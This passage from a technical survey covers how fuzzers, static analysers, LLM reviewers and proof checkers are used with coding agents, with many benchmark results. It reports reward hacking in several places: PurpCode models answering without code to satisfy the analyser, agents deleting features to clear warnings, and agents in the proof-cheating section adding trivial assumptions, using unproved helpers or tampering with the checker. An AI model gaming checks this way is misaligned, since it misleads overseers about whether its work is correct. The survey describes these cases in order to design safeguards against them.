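The fourth step makes the biggest difference. Only one in 4.3 billion random inputs starts with "PACK", but a coverage-guided fuzzer can find the letters one at a time. If it sets one random byte of an eight-byte input to a random value, it gets the next letter right about once in 2,048 tries. Finding all four letters then takes about 8,000 tries, if the fuzzer always works from its best input. It loses this advantage if the function compares all four bytes at once, because a partial match then reaches no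 new branch.

Reaching the faulty line may not reveal the bug, because many memory errors produce no visible failure. The write to `name[64]` might change an unrelated variable, and the program might still return normally. AddressSanitizer, a companion tool to ThreadSanitizer, puts guard zones around each block of memory and checks every read and write against a map of the valid bytes. If the program writes into a guard zone, the tool stops it and reports the line responsible. It misses a write that overflows from one field into the next within the same block. Other sanitisers catch integer overflow or the use of uninitialised memory.

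### Agents that write fuzzing harnesses

Writing the harness used to require an expert, but language models now do much of it. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) notes that one such system, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, has added harnesses to real projects through OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software.

*Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) had agents write fuzzing harnesses for widely used libraries that already had harnesses in OSS-Fuzz. The new harnesses covered a median of 26% more of the code in the targeted methods, but only 6% more across whole packages. Each took about ten minutes and $3.20 to write. Twelve-hour fuzzing campaigns found three unreported bugs, all in methods that the old harnesses already reached.

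A bad harness produces false crashes. If it calls `parse` with eight bytes of data and a size of 100, even a repaired `parse` will read past the end of the data. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) ran generated harnesses for an hour each, and 5 to 10% of them crashed. Manual checks traced these crashes to mistakes in the harnesses, not to bugs in the code under test. *SAFuzz* (2026), which presents a system that fuzzes model-written code for timeouts, overflows and slow algorithms, attributes many false crashes to harnesses that get the input constraints wrong. An agent should therefore check that a function is meant to accept the crashing call before changing the function.

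The Java experiment measured coverage and new bugs in existing libraries, so it doesn't show how many faults an agent would remove by fuzzing code it had just written.

### What an analyser can conclude without a run

Abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. One common description is a range. In `parse`, n is a byte, so its range is 0 to 255. The range of i starts as 0 to 0, then grows to 0 to 1 after one pass and 0 to 2 after two. To avoid following every pass, the analyser jumps to "0 or more", a step called widening. It then applies the loop condition i < n, which limits i inside the loop to 0 to 254. Since `name` has only positions 0 to 63, the analyser warns about the write.

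If the agent adds `if n > 64: return`, i is at most 63 inside the loop. Every write is then safe for every packet, which fuzzing could not establish no matter how many runs passed.

The agent also adds `if n > size - 5: return`, which makes the read safe, but the analyser still warns about the read. It computes ranges of 5 to 68 for 5 + i and at least 5 for size, but doesn't record that n is at most size - 5. An analyser that tracks linear relations between variables would avoid this false alarm but would need more computation.

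Taint tracking follows untrusted data from sources, where it enters the program, to sinks, where it could do harm. A rule lists both. In the download worker, `job.name` is a source and the file write is a sink. The name stays tainted when the worker joins it to "downloads/", so the analyser reports a path from one to the other. The analyser must track tainted data into and out of the job queue, or it will lose the name there and miss the flaw. It must also recognise the functions that make a name safe. If the project has its own, the analyser may not recognise them and may keep warning after the repair.

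The argument behind Rice's theorem also rules out an analyser that is sound, raises no false alarms and always finishes without help. Sound abstract interpreters can raise false alarms. Some verifiers instead need a person to write annotations, so they are not fully automatic.

The analysers in most agent experiments can miss faults and raise false alarms because they are designed to scan large projects quickly. Bandit and Semgrep mainly match patterns in the syntax, while CodeQL stores the code in a database and can follow data across functions. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) acknowledges that CodeQL can warn about harmless code and miss faults that depend on exact paths, values or run-time behaviour.

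### Fewer warnings, and somewhat fewer faults

In an early experiment, *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o's Python code was checked with the security scanner Bandit and the style checker Pylint, and the model was then asked to fix the problems these tools reported. Over ten rounds, security issues fell from more than 40% to 13%. Bandit was used both to give feedback and to measure the result, so these figures reflect its warnings rather than confirmed faults.

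In one of the paper's examples, Bandit warned about a database query that pasted a table name into its text. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, and the paper counts the issue as resolved. But an SQLite placeholder can stand for a value, not a table name, so the new query fails every time. The full method rejects code that fails its tests, which would catch this mistake if a test ran the query.

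Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, kept the two measures separate. In their Steering method, Semgrep checks the program after each new line. If Semgrep issues a warning, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and a recommendation to the prompt, and lets the model continue. They compared Steering with FDSP, which repairs finished programs using Bandit's reports, and with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own code without an analyser.

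The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions.

| Method | Works, no warnings | Works and is secure | Works | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 10.0% | 52.5% | 96.3% | 1× |
| Steering | 57.1% | 64.4% | 82.2% | 1.7× |
| FDSP | 53.9% | 66.2% | 77.6% | 9.8× |
| Self-Refine | 26.5% | 63.5% | 89.5% | 18.3× |

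Steering raised the share of working programs without warnings by 47 points, but the share that both worked and were secure by only 12. It also left more programs broken. Self-Refine improved security almost as much without an analyser, so the analyser's main benefit here was saving tokens. The time savings were smaller, because running Semgrep after every line made steering 9.6 times as slow as generation without feedback.

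The second column is uncertain because a language model judged security on RiskyPy. Two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed with each other on only 66% of them, and the model agreed with each expert slightly more often.

None of the methods significantly improved the security of code from the two older Qwen2.5 models. Across all three models and four analyser-guided methods, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that worked and were secure rose significantly in only two.

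RiskyPy also favours analysers by design. On SecEvalPlus, where the grader runs security tests, between 62% and 87% of the working programs were insecure, and the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of those. Repairing every flagged program would still have left more than 94% of the insecure ones unfixed.

### Agents that obey the warning and break the program

On BaxBench's web backends, the analyser made results worse. The tests reach each server from outside its container, so the task requires the server to accept connections from any address. Semgrep has a rule against this. The prompt instructed models to ignore advice that conflicted with the task, but they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of servers that worked and withstood attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. Fewer attacks succeeded, partly because they could no longer reach many of the servers.

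Warnings with a simple, local repair worked better. One rule requires a safer XML parser with the same interface. DeepSeek fixed the program in 30 of 99 such cases and broke it in 2. For a rule about running text through a system shell, it fixed 4 of 45 and broke 5. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out warnings that conflict with the task, and suggest letting the model either fix the flagged code or justify it from the specification. The second idea would need a check on the justifications, since a model could also learn to argue against correct warnings.

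An agent can remove a warning by deleting the feature that triggers it instead of fixing the defect. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Most of the defects broke project rules, such as a ban on one layer of the code importing another. Three Claude models tried to repair each change five times, with and without findings from a commercial checker. A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept its feature.

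| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Cost per change, alone and with findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | $0.18, $0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | $0.06, $0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | $0.91, $1.73 |

These gains are far larger than those Lunghi and colleagues reported, because the checker encoded the project's rules, while the agents working alone mostly had to guess them. The experiment therefore largely measures how much it helps an agent to be told the rule and where the code breaks it. The two groups also got different instructions, no agent could compile or run the code, and Wynter's company sells the checker.

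Without the checker, Fable 5.1 got rid of the defect by removing the feature in 44 of 125 runs. It did so in 17 runs when it had the checker's findings, and in none when the checker also reported deleted files. Reporting deleted files does not catch every removal, because some agents kept a file but removed the new behaviour inside it.

An incomplete list of findings can also make an agent less thorough. One change broke four calls to a function, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and stopped. Without the checker, it repaired all four calls every time.

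### Feedback from attacks that ran

A warning is easier to trust when it comes with an input that triggers the fault. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea in FALCON, a system described in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. One model writes scripts that attack the new code but don't specify the expected result. FALCON runs the scripts and records what the code does. Fixed rules then check for signs of a successful attack, such as a crash, a sanitiser report or an unexpected command, and a second model judges unclear cases.

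The attack scripts also need checking, because some replace the function they are supposed to test, or open the secret file themselves and then report a leak. FALCON discards these scripts, which made up about 11% of the total in one set of experiments.

Le and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini five rounds to repair its code on CWEval, a benchmark with 119 tasks. The hidden tests checked both function and security.

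| Source of feedback | Improvement by its own verdicts | Improvement on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A model that reads the code | 16.0 points | none |
| A model that writes tests with expected results | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

CodeQL produced a small but real gain of about eight tasks. The model that only read the code reported three times as much progress but made none. One reason is that flaws are hard to find by reading code. On labelled examples, GPT-5.2 judged security correctly 61% of the time from the source and 88% of the time from a record of what the program did. Crashes and sanitiser reports alone identified 68% of the insecure runs, with false alarms on about 2% of the secure ones.

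The gains were smaller in full repositories. On the SusVibes tasks, FALCON raised the share of patches that passed the security tests by 3 to 5 points, depending on the model, and slightly improved functional correctness. With GPT-5.4, the share rose from 20% to 25%, so most patches still failed the security tests. FALCON can report only flaws that one of its attacks triggers, and large projects have many more places to search for them.

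### Training on an analyser's verdicts

Warnings can serve as training rewards as well as guide repairs. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), for example, lowers the reward for code that passes its tests but triggers serious Bandit findings. Training optimises code against the tool's findings far more strongly than a few rounds of repair do, so any gap between those findings and real security matters more.

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) rewarded models when Amazon's analyser CodeGuru found nothing wrong with their answers. The models learned to answer without code, which always counted as "secure". The team then reserved the full reward for answers that contained secure code, and gave refusals 0.8 because some requests should be refused.

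With that change, training greatly improved results as measured by the analysers. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the share of secure code rose from 64.9% to 76.6% on a benchmark that CodeGuru grades, and from 39.6% to 98.4% on one that CodeQL grades. On the Python part of CWEval, which also runs the code, the score rose from 48% to 52%. Every score on that part is a multiple of 4%, so the improvement may be a single task out of 25. Performance on ordinary programming tasks barely changed.

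SafeCoder, an older training method in the same comparison, scored 97.9% when measured with CodeQL but 20% on CWEval. Its score on a set of ordinary programming tasks fell from 79.9% to 48.8%.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaced the analyser with a trained reward model. They argue that analysers are too slow for training, detect only a fixed list of weaknesses and often need code that compiles. (Liu and colleagues reduced the delay by analysing thousands of snippets in batches, in under a minute.) On four test sets, the reward model found 81% of the vulnerable samples on average, and 59% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable.

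To discourage programs that are empty or stripped of most of their code, the reward compares each answer with the original program the model wrote before training. Code judged secure scores higher when its length and structure are similar to the original's. Under this formula, a secure program that closely matches the original earns about 8 points, the original insecure program earns 2, and an empty answer loses 3.

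The gains were modest. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a combined score for safety and function rose from 32.5% to 35.8% across two benchmarks, and from 32.9% to 34.3% on CWEval alone. For CodeLlama-7B, the CWEval score fell by about one percentage point. The reward is computed without running the code, so it does not penalise a program that has the right structure but produces the wrong result.

Le and colleagues trained the same small models with rewards from a static analyser, a learned judge or FALCON, each combined with ordinary unit tests. Every model improved on its own reward. With 7 billion parameters, 57.1% of programs worked and were secure after training with the analyser, 54.5% with the judge and 68.7% with FALCON. Adding FALCON to either of the others raised the result above 70%. With 3 billion parameters, the models trained with the analyser or the judge eventually scored lower on hidden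 tests while their rewards kept rising. FALCON reused stored attacks during training, so its models may have learned to resist those attacks in particular.

Models learn to satisfy the tool without making the code safer, and in PurpCode the shortcut was obvious. These experiments don't show that models intend to hide flaws, because a model that removed only the patterns an analyser recognises would produce the same numbers.

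### Language models as reviewers

A model can also review a change before anyone merges it. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine large systems, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Eight frontier models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol found the most. Anthropic's security review program raised the rate by 7.7 points at a higher cost. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered it by 8.3 points, mostly because of cases in which it reported nothing.

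These are impressive results on code that expert human reviewers had let through. But the rates don't count false alarms, and the share of warnings that are false depends on how rare vulnerabilities are. Suppose one change in a hundred introduces a vulnerability, and a reviewer catches 78% of those changes but also flags 5% of harmless ones. Only about 14% of its warnings would be right.

A reviewer can also reject a bad change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) therefore scores separately whether a reviewer reached the right verdict, identified the actual flaw and supported it with evidence from the code, all of which an agent needs to repair the change.

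Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents, some of them told to look for objections, unanimously endorsed a flaw in OpenSSL that did not exist. The paper concludes that adversarial review needs actual tests as well. It also reports that the curl project closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

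General review comments may not cover project rules either. In Wynter's experiment, comments from GitHub Copilot in its default configuration did not significantly change how often agents repaired the planted defects. When a change was already correct, the comments led agents to edit the code in 12 of 15 runs for each model.

### False alarms, missed flaws and the replies

In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) ran CodeQL on 167 vulnerable versions of Java projects. The ten noisiest queries raised 19,456 false alarms, while eight of their results matched the known vulnerabilities. These figures overstate CodeQL's usual error rate because the researchers deliberately chose the worst queries. An agent that acted on every alert would still have made many unnecessary edits.

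In a sample of 500 false alarms, 37% occurred because CodeQL did not recognise a check or restriction. Another 29% were in code that attackers don't reach, such as tests, and 28% involved data that the project had good reason to trust. Most of these causes were specific to the project, so the researchers rewrote the queries to account for them. The new queries removed 82% of the sampled false alarms but only 16% of all the results, and they lost one of the eight true results.

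Agents can do some of this rewriting. Codex and Claude Code adapted the researchers' queries to new projects in 56% to 62% of 50 tasks when given those queries as templates, compared with 28% without templates. A person should approve such changes, since an agent that can edit the analyser's rules can also turn off a correct warning.

Better queries help less when the flaw is something missing from the code. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that analysers are good at flagging dangerous code, but that a missing permission check often leaves a rule with nothing to match. Business rules are harder still, because a general tool doesn't come with rules such as that a shop must never refund more than the customer paid. In Wynter's study, nine free analysers together detected 8 of the 31 planted defects, while the commercial checker detected all of them because it had the projects' rules. The practical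 response is to write such rules down, which also gives a fuzzer specific rules to test.

Static analysers also miss faults of the kinds they are designed to find. *Broken by Default* (2026) used the solver Z3 to find values that trigger arithmetic faults in AI-written programs. Semgrep, Bandit and three analysers for C flagged only 2 of 90 such programs, and CodeQL flagged none. Z3's values show that a calculation can go wrong, but an attacker can exploit the fault only if they can supply those values.

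*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) also found both false alarms and missed vulnerabilities when it compared Semgrep's results with human labels for 1,080 model-written samples. According to the human labels, 61% of the samples were secure. Semgrep classed almost the same share as secure, but only 65% of its reports matched the human labels. The totals were close because many of the errors cancelled out.

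*Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested three small open models in place of a static analyser. They took 10 to 12 hours to scan 224 files, raised many false alarms and had very low accuracy. Frontier models are much better, as the results on real changes show, but their reports also need confirmation.

An agent can treat a warning from a fuzzer or static analyser as a possible fault to investigate. It should try to write an input that triggers the fault, keep that input as a test, repair the code, and check that the ordinary tests still pass. If it can't trigger the fault, it can still make a simple, local repair or explain to the user why it left the code alone.

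### What each tool can establish

In the table, a tool confirms a property if it shows that the property holds in every run that the tool's assumptions cover. It refutes a property if it produces a failure that someone can check. Any other result is a suggestion.

| Tool | Can confirm | Can refute | Can only suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer with sanitisers | Nothing, unless it tries every possible case | Memory safety; any rule written as an assertion; a fixed time or memory cap | That a loop never ends, after a timeout |
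| Replayed attack | Only that this attack fails under the test conditions | Freedom from path escapes, injection and leaks | That similar attacks would fail |
| Sound abstract interpreter | No out-of-bounds access or overflow | Usually nothing, since a warning may be false | Possible memory errors |
| Pattern or taint analyser (Semgrep, Bandit, CodeQL) | Nothing | Nothing until a run reproduces the flaw | Injection, path escapes, unsafe parsing |
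| ThreadSanitizer | Nothing | Freedom from data races | Little beyond the runs it observed |
| Model checker for threads | No deadlock or failed assertion, within its bounds | The same properties, with a replayable interleaving | Correctness beyond those bounds |
| Termination prover | That a loop ends, for the arithmetic it assumes | That a loop ends, with a valid witness | Nothing, when it answers "unknown" |
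| Static cost analyser | An upper limit on steps, for the costs it assumes | Usually nothing, since its limit may be too high | Running time in seconds |
| Language model as reviewer | Nothing | Nothing until a run or a proof supports it | Any flaw, including missing permission checks and broken business rules |

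## Experiments with machine-checked proofs

A machine-checked proof can confirm that a waiting job eventually runs, however long the queue is, which none of the tools in that table can do. Someone has to state the requirement precisely, and an agent or a person has to find the proof. Writing such proofs used to require scarce experts, but language models became much better at it during 2026.

### What a proof checker accepts

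A proof checker accepts a proof of a statement only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel makes this check. The result doesn't depend on how the agent found the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof checking suits language models well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof they produce and the agent can try again.

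*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., 2026) gives the example of a function that reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer, or returns 0 if the result doesn't fit. Each pass of its loop moves the last digit of `cur` to the end of `res`, so for the input 123, (`cur`, `res`) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The proof uses an invariant: both numbers are non-negative, and reversing the rest of `cur` onto `res` gives the expected answer. This holds at the start and every pass preserves it, so when `cur` reaches 0, `res` is the answer. The proof covers every allowed input. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the Lean version, about 150 lines, in roughly two minutes.

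A user who relies on a Lean proof still has to trust the exact statement, the permitted axioms and the kernel that checks the proof, according to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026). An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, and an agent that could add its own could "prove" anything. Some shortcuts also add an axiom that compiled code computed the right result, so the user has to trust the compiler too. The choice of axioms can change a score. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 100 of 100 tasks under the benchmark's own rules, but 89 when the count excluded proofs with disallowed axioms.

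Other checkers require more trust. The TLA+ Proof System, or TLAPS, breaks a proof into small claims and sends them to separate solvers, so a bug in TLAPS or a solver could cause it to accept an invalid proof. While building the benchmark *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that TLAPS expanded one kind of nested definition incorrectly, and they rewrote the affected specification to avoid the bug.

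### Proving that a waiting job runs

TLA+ is a language for specifying concurrent and distributed systems. A specification in it usually has the form

Spec = Init ∧ □[Next] ∧ F.

Init describes the starting states, and Next lists the steps that the system may take. The box means "always", and the brackets also allow steps in which nothing changes. Init and Next therefore permit a run in which no thread ever takes a step, so nobody can prove progress from them alone. F adds fairness assumptions that rule out such runs. Weak fairness for an action means that if the action stays possible, the system eventually takes it. Strong fairness means that the system eventually takes the action if it keeps becoming possible, even with gaps in between.

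A progress claim often has the form "P leads to Q": whenever P holds, Q holds then or later. One of Lamport's rules proves this for an action A with weak fairness, after three checks:

1. While P holds, every step either keeps P true or makes Q true.
2. If P holds and the system takes A, Q becomes true.
3. While P holds, A is possible.

Suppose that P holds and Q never does. The first check implies that P stays true forever, so the third check implies that A stays possible. Fairness then forces the system to take A, which makes Q true and contradicts the assumption.

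For the download worker, P could be "an ordinary job is waiting", Q "that job has started" and A "a free worker takes a job". The second check fails because the worker takes an urgent job instead if there is one. Counting the jobs ahead in the queue doesn't help, since each new urgent job raises the count. No proof exists, because the job can wait forever even in a run that is fair to every thread.

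Suppose the agent adds a rule: after three urgent jobs in a row, the next free worker takes the oldest ordinary job. Let a be the number of ordinary jobs ahead of ours. Let u be the number of urgent jobs taken since the last ordinary one, counting no higher than 3. The measure is

m = 4a + 3 − u.

Taking an urgent job raises u by 1, so m falls by 1. Taking an ordinary job ahead of ours lowers a by 1 and resets u to 0, so m falls by 4 − u, which is at least 1. New arrivals don't change m, because new ordinary jobs go behind ours. So whenever a worker takes a job, either our job starts or m falls. Like a ranking function, m can't fall forever, so our job eventually starts.

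The third check still needs a free worker. The endless retry could occupy every worker, so the proof depends on fixing that flaw first, for example with a limit of five fetches. The proof also assumes that the operating system keeps running each thread and that every file write finishes.

The measure also bounds the wait. With five ordinary jobs ahead, our job starts within 24 takes. If fetching for one job lasts at most 50 seconds, the wait is at most about 20 minutes, plus small overheads, even with a single worker.

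### TLAPS-Bench

Cheng and colleagues collected 265 such requirements from 95 TLA+ specifications of real systems and protocols. Agents had already proved most of the easier ones, so the experiment used 70 hard targets from 12 specifications. The agent got a specification and a property but no hints about the proof. It could use model checkers, which quickly refute a bad invariant by finding a run that breaks it, but only a proof that passed TLAPS counted.

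One target comes from etcd, a database whose servers elect a leader for each numbered term. The property to prove is that no term has two leaders. It is true, but too weak to prove step by step because it leaves out how leaders get elected. Most of the work in proofs like this is finding extra facts that strengthen the property. The agent added two: every leader has votes from a majority, and each server votes for at most one candidate per term. Any two majorities share a server, so two leaders in one term would both need that server's vote, which it can give to only one of them.

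The table gives results at the highest effort setting. A target counts as proved if any of three runs proved it, and the costs include failed attempts.

| Model | Targets proved, of 70 | Total cost | Cost per proved target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 | $329 | $11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | $1,086 | $36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 | $5,602 | $373 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | $31 | $4 |

At low effort, Sol proved 25 targets for $98, so six more targets cost another $231. Cheng and colleagues tested only GPT models.

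Sol and Astra each proved all 15 targets for FLASH, a protocol that keeps processors' copies of the same memory consistent. The targets include liveness properties, which no number of test runs could have confirmed. For etcd, Sol proved that each term has one leader and that the servers' logs match, but it did not prove that committed entries survive.

Sol proved none of the 18 targets for ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other distributed programs. Astra proved two of them, both about leadership. It treated both votes and acknowledgements as claims of support for a leader, so one argument could cover many kinds of step. Terra wrote about 13,000 lines trying to prove the same two properties but finished neither proof. No model proved that Wildfire, another memory protocol, meets its specification.

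Most failed attempts were incomplete proofs, often because the agent never found a strong enough invariant. In 537 others, the agent handed the whole target to an automated solver without breaking it down. In both cases the agent failed to find a proof, which doesn't suggest that the property is false.

### Linking temporal claims to code

A TLA+ proof is about a design. The running program is written separately, usually in another language, and can change without anyone updating the specification. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) takes a first step towards solving this problem by translating TLA+ into Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, so that code, specification and proof can share one language.

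The experiment started from 16,459 pairs of a specification and a property. A fixed set of translation rules produced 5,160 usable problems, and agents proved 3,094 of them. A language model translated more of the pairs. Agents proved the model's translations of 492 out of 500 sampled problems that they had already proved in the rule-based translation. A typical proof cost about $2.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro solved all 40 problems chosen for comparing models. Liveness problems were the hardest type. In one of the two translations, the 11 models succeeded in 58 of 110 attempts at liveness problems, compared with 73 to 76 for each of the other three types. The top scores are far higher than those in *TLAPS-Bench*, partly because Strelbytska and colleagues kept only problems with a known proof, while Cheng and colleagues kept problems that agents had found hard.

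Strelbytska and colleagues write that TLAPS, one of the older tools, can't provide satisfactory proofs of arbitrary temporal properties, but Cheng and colleagues call this a misunderstanding. The FLASH results show that agents can prove at least some difficult liveness properties with TLAPS.

*TLA-Verus* doesn't yet connect any of its proofs to a running program. Making that connection takes a refinement proof, which shows that the specification allows everything the code can do. Strelbytska and colleagues leave this to future work, though they note that an earlier project, Anvil, wrote such proofs for programs that manage computing clusters.

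### Lean proofs about ordinary functions

Most other experiments concern single-threaded functions. In Amrollahi and colleagues' study, 60% of Claude Opus 4.6's programs for the Lean benchmark Verina passed their tests but were proved neither correct nor incorrect. For GPT-5.1, the figure was 53%. On the harder benchmark VeriBench, each model proved only one program correct.

Across both models and both benchmarks, 382 programs passed the tests, and neither model proved any of them wrong. According to the paper, most of the unproved programs are probably correct, so the 60% figure measures how often a proof was missing rather than how often a program had a hidden bug.

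Later systems have mostly closed this gap on small tasks. In March, *WybeCoder* (2026) reported proving or refuting 55% of Verina's tasks at small budgets, up from 15%. By November, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Eureka*, had proved 188 of the 189 tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model without special training. They refuted the last one, whose statement lacked a necessary precondition. The average cost was about six cents a task.

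The comparison with Amrollahi and colleagues is inexact because Eureka received Verina's own programs, while the earlier models had to prove programs they had just written. Eureka's model could also produce up to 300,000 tokens in one turn, compared with 4,096 per call in the earlier study. But Eureka also wrote and proved all 77 programs in another set, AlgoVeri, so the supplied code explains only part of the gain.

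Serbanuta and colleagues, who built the verifier they tested, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to prove 1,325 theorems about 1,007 Rust programs. It proved all of them, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. A second run, which tried the cheaper GPT-6 Luna first, reduced the total recorded cost from $1,792 to $643. In the benchmark's original evaluation, which checked one answer per problem, the best model proved 14%.

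Proving statements about larger or more realistic code is harder. EasyProver, the system that Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues built, settled every Verina task but proved only 1,054 of 2,000 statements about Rust programs translated into Lean, when given 30 minutes for each. A proof about translated code has to show that no addition overflows and no index is out of range, even where this doesn't affect the answer. Some of the statements were deliberately false, so even a perfect prover could not have proved all 2,000.

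*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write whole repositories and prove them correct. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, finished 27 of the 43 repositories within 90 minutes each. It proved 87% of the individual specifications, but the rest often needed invariants that many functions share. The repositories include almost no concurrent protocols.

| Tasks | System | Did it also write the program? | Result | Average cost |
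|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Yes | 29 of 189 proved | – |
| Verina | Eureka | No | 188 of 189 proved, 1 refuted | $0.06 per task |
| AlgoVeri | Eureka | Yes | 77 of 77 proved | $0.09 per task |
| VeriContest (Rust) | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 1,325 of 1,325 proved | $1.35 per proof |
| Translated Rust | EasyProver | No | 1,054 of 2,000 proved | – |
| Whole repositories | GPT-5.5 | Yes | 27 of 43 completed | – |

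The costs are token charges at list prices. They leave out the work of writing and checking specifications, which may be the larger expense for a new program.

### Attempts to cheat the checker

An agent under pressure to produce an accepted proof may try to get one accepted without proving the target. Cheng and colleagues saw agents add an assumption that made the target trivial, rely on a helper statement they had not proved, and tamper with the checker so that it always reported success. In *Vero*, the grader rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's unfinished specifications for cheating.

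The safeguards are fairly simple. The grader keeps the program model and the target statement where the agent can't edit them, allows only approved axioms, and checks every helper statement that the proof uses. It runs the final check in a fresh environment with its own copy of the tools. A coding agent's harness should do the same, because an agent's report that a proof passed is no more reliable than its report that the tests passed.

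Agents can also give up too soon by declaring a true property false. In *TLAPS-Bench*, an agent must support such a claim with a run that violates the property, and nine attempts failed because the supposed counterexample was wrong.

These measures protect a fixed statement, but they don't help when the agent writes the statement, because it can choose one that is easy to prove.

### Wrong and empty specifications

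*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) checked CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks with human-written specifications. It found arguably wrong specifications in 80 tasks, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. In 13 more tasks, the English description had another reasonable reading. A proof based on the wrong reading would be valid but would not give users what they wanted.

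Cheng and colleagues found 46 specification issues while building *TLAPS-Bench*. One MongoDB specification let a single transaction read through two routers with different timestamps, which broke the promised isolation between transactions. Earlier model checking had missed the flaw because it used only one router.

A specification can also be too weak. Amrollahi and colleagues formalised a bug in a function from SymPy, a mathematics library. The function should produce only rearrangements that move every item. Their specification requires that any rearrangement the function accepts has no item in its original place, so a function that rejects everything satisfies it. They kept the specification weak deliberately, to isolate one bug, but an agent could write one like it by accident. The download worker, for example, would satisfy "no file lands outside the downloads folder" if it never wrote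 a file.

In the extreme case, the specification is vacuous. If a theorem assumes that a number is both above 10 and below 5, no input meets the condition and every program passes. *TLA-Verus* discarded 1,380 translated problems as trivial or vacuous. Comparing two specifications doesn't always reveal a fault. Sosso and colleagues found that CLEVER's equivalence check accepts two specifications that no program can satisfy, because the two are logically equivalent.

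An agent can test a specification much as it tests code. Serbanuta and colleagues tested whether their specifications accepted correct outputs and rejected altered ones. This validated 658 of the 1,007 specifications, and agents reviewed the others individually or in samples. An agent can also prove that at least one input meets the specification's assumptions, and put a known bug back into the code to confirm that the correctness proof fails. A person should still read the final statement, because none of these checks shows that it matches what the user meant.

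Specifications often don't limit running time. *P3* (2026) points out that Verina and AlgoVeri set no such limits, so an agent can satisfy them with an exponential-time program. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove. A proof that covers only which names are accepted would not rule out the worker's quadratic scan.

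### Differences between the model and the system

Even a good specification may describe a model that differs from the program. *SYSMOBENCH* (Cheng, Tang et al., 2025) tested how well language models write TLA+ models of existing code, including an operating system lock and the code that keeps etcd's servers in agreement. It checked each TLA+ model by recording the program's steps and testing whether the model allowed the same sequence. The language models of 2025 did well on the small lock but poorly on large systems. Newer ones have probably improved, but the check will still cover only the recorded runs.

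Projects that translate code automatically rely on tests too. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of their translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched that of the original Rust. This is good evidence that the translation works, but only a finite number of inputs were tested. The proof covers every input to the translated program, but confidence that it also applies to the original depends on testing and on trust in the translator.

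Proofs usually rely on assumptions about hardware and timing. Verus has markers for assuming facts about hardware, libraries and the environment without proof. Suppose a database adds a record to its log, then updates an index in a separate write. If the proof's model of the system leaves out power failures, the proof can show that the log and index always agree, even though a power cut between the writes would leave them inconsistent. A proof that a program gives correct answers also doesn't rule out leaking information through response times, unless the model includes time.

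The proof about the waiting job assumes that threads keep running, fetches return within ten seconds, and file writes finish. A full disk or a frozen network drive could break the last assumption, and the job might then wait forever despite the proof. The agent should save these assumptions with the proof and test the ones it can, for example by making a file write hang and checking that the worker gives up.

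## Records of what agents run and what fails in use

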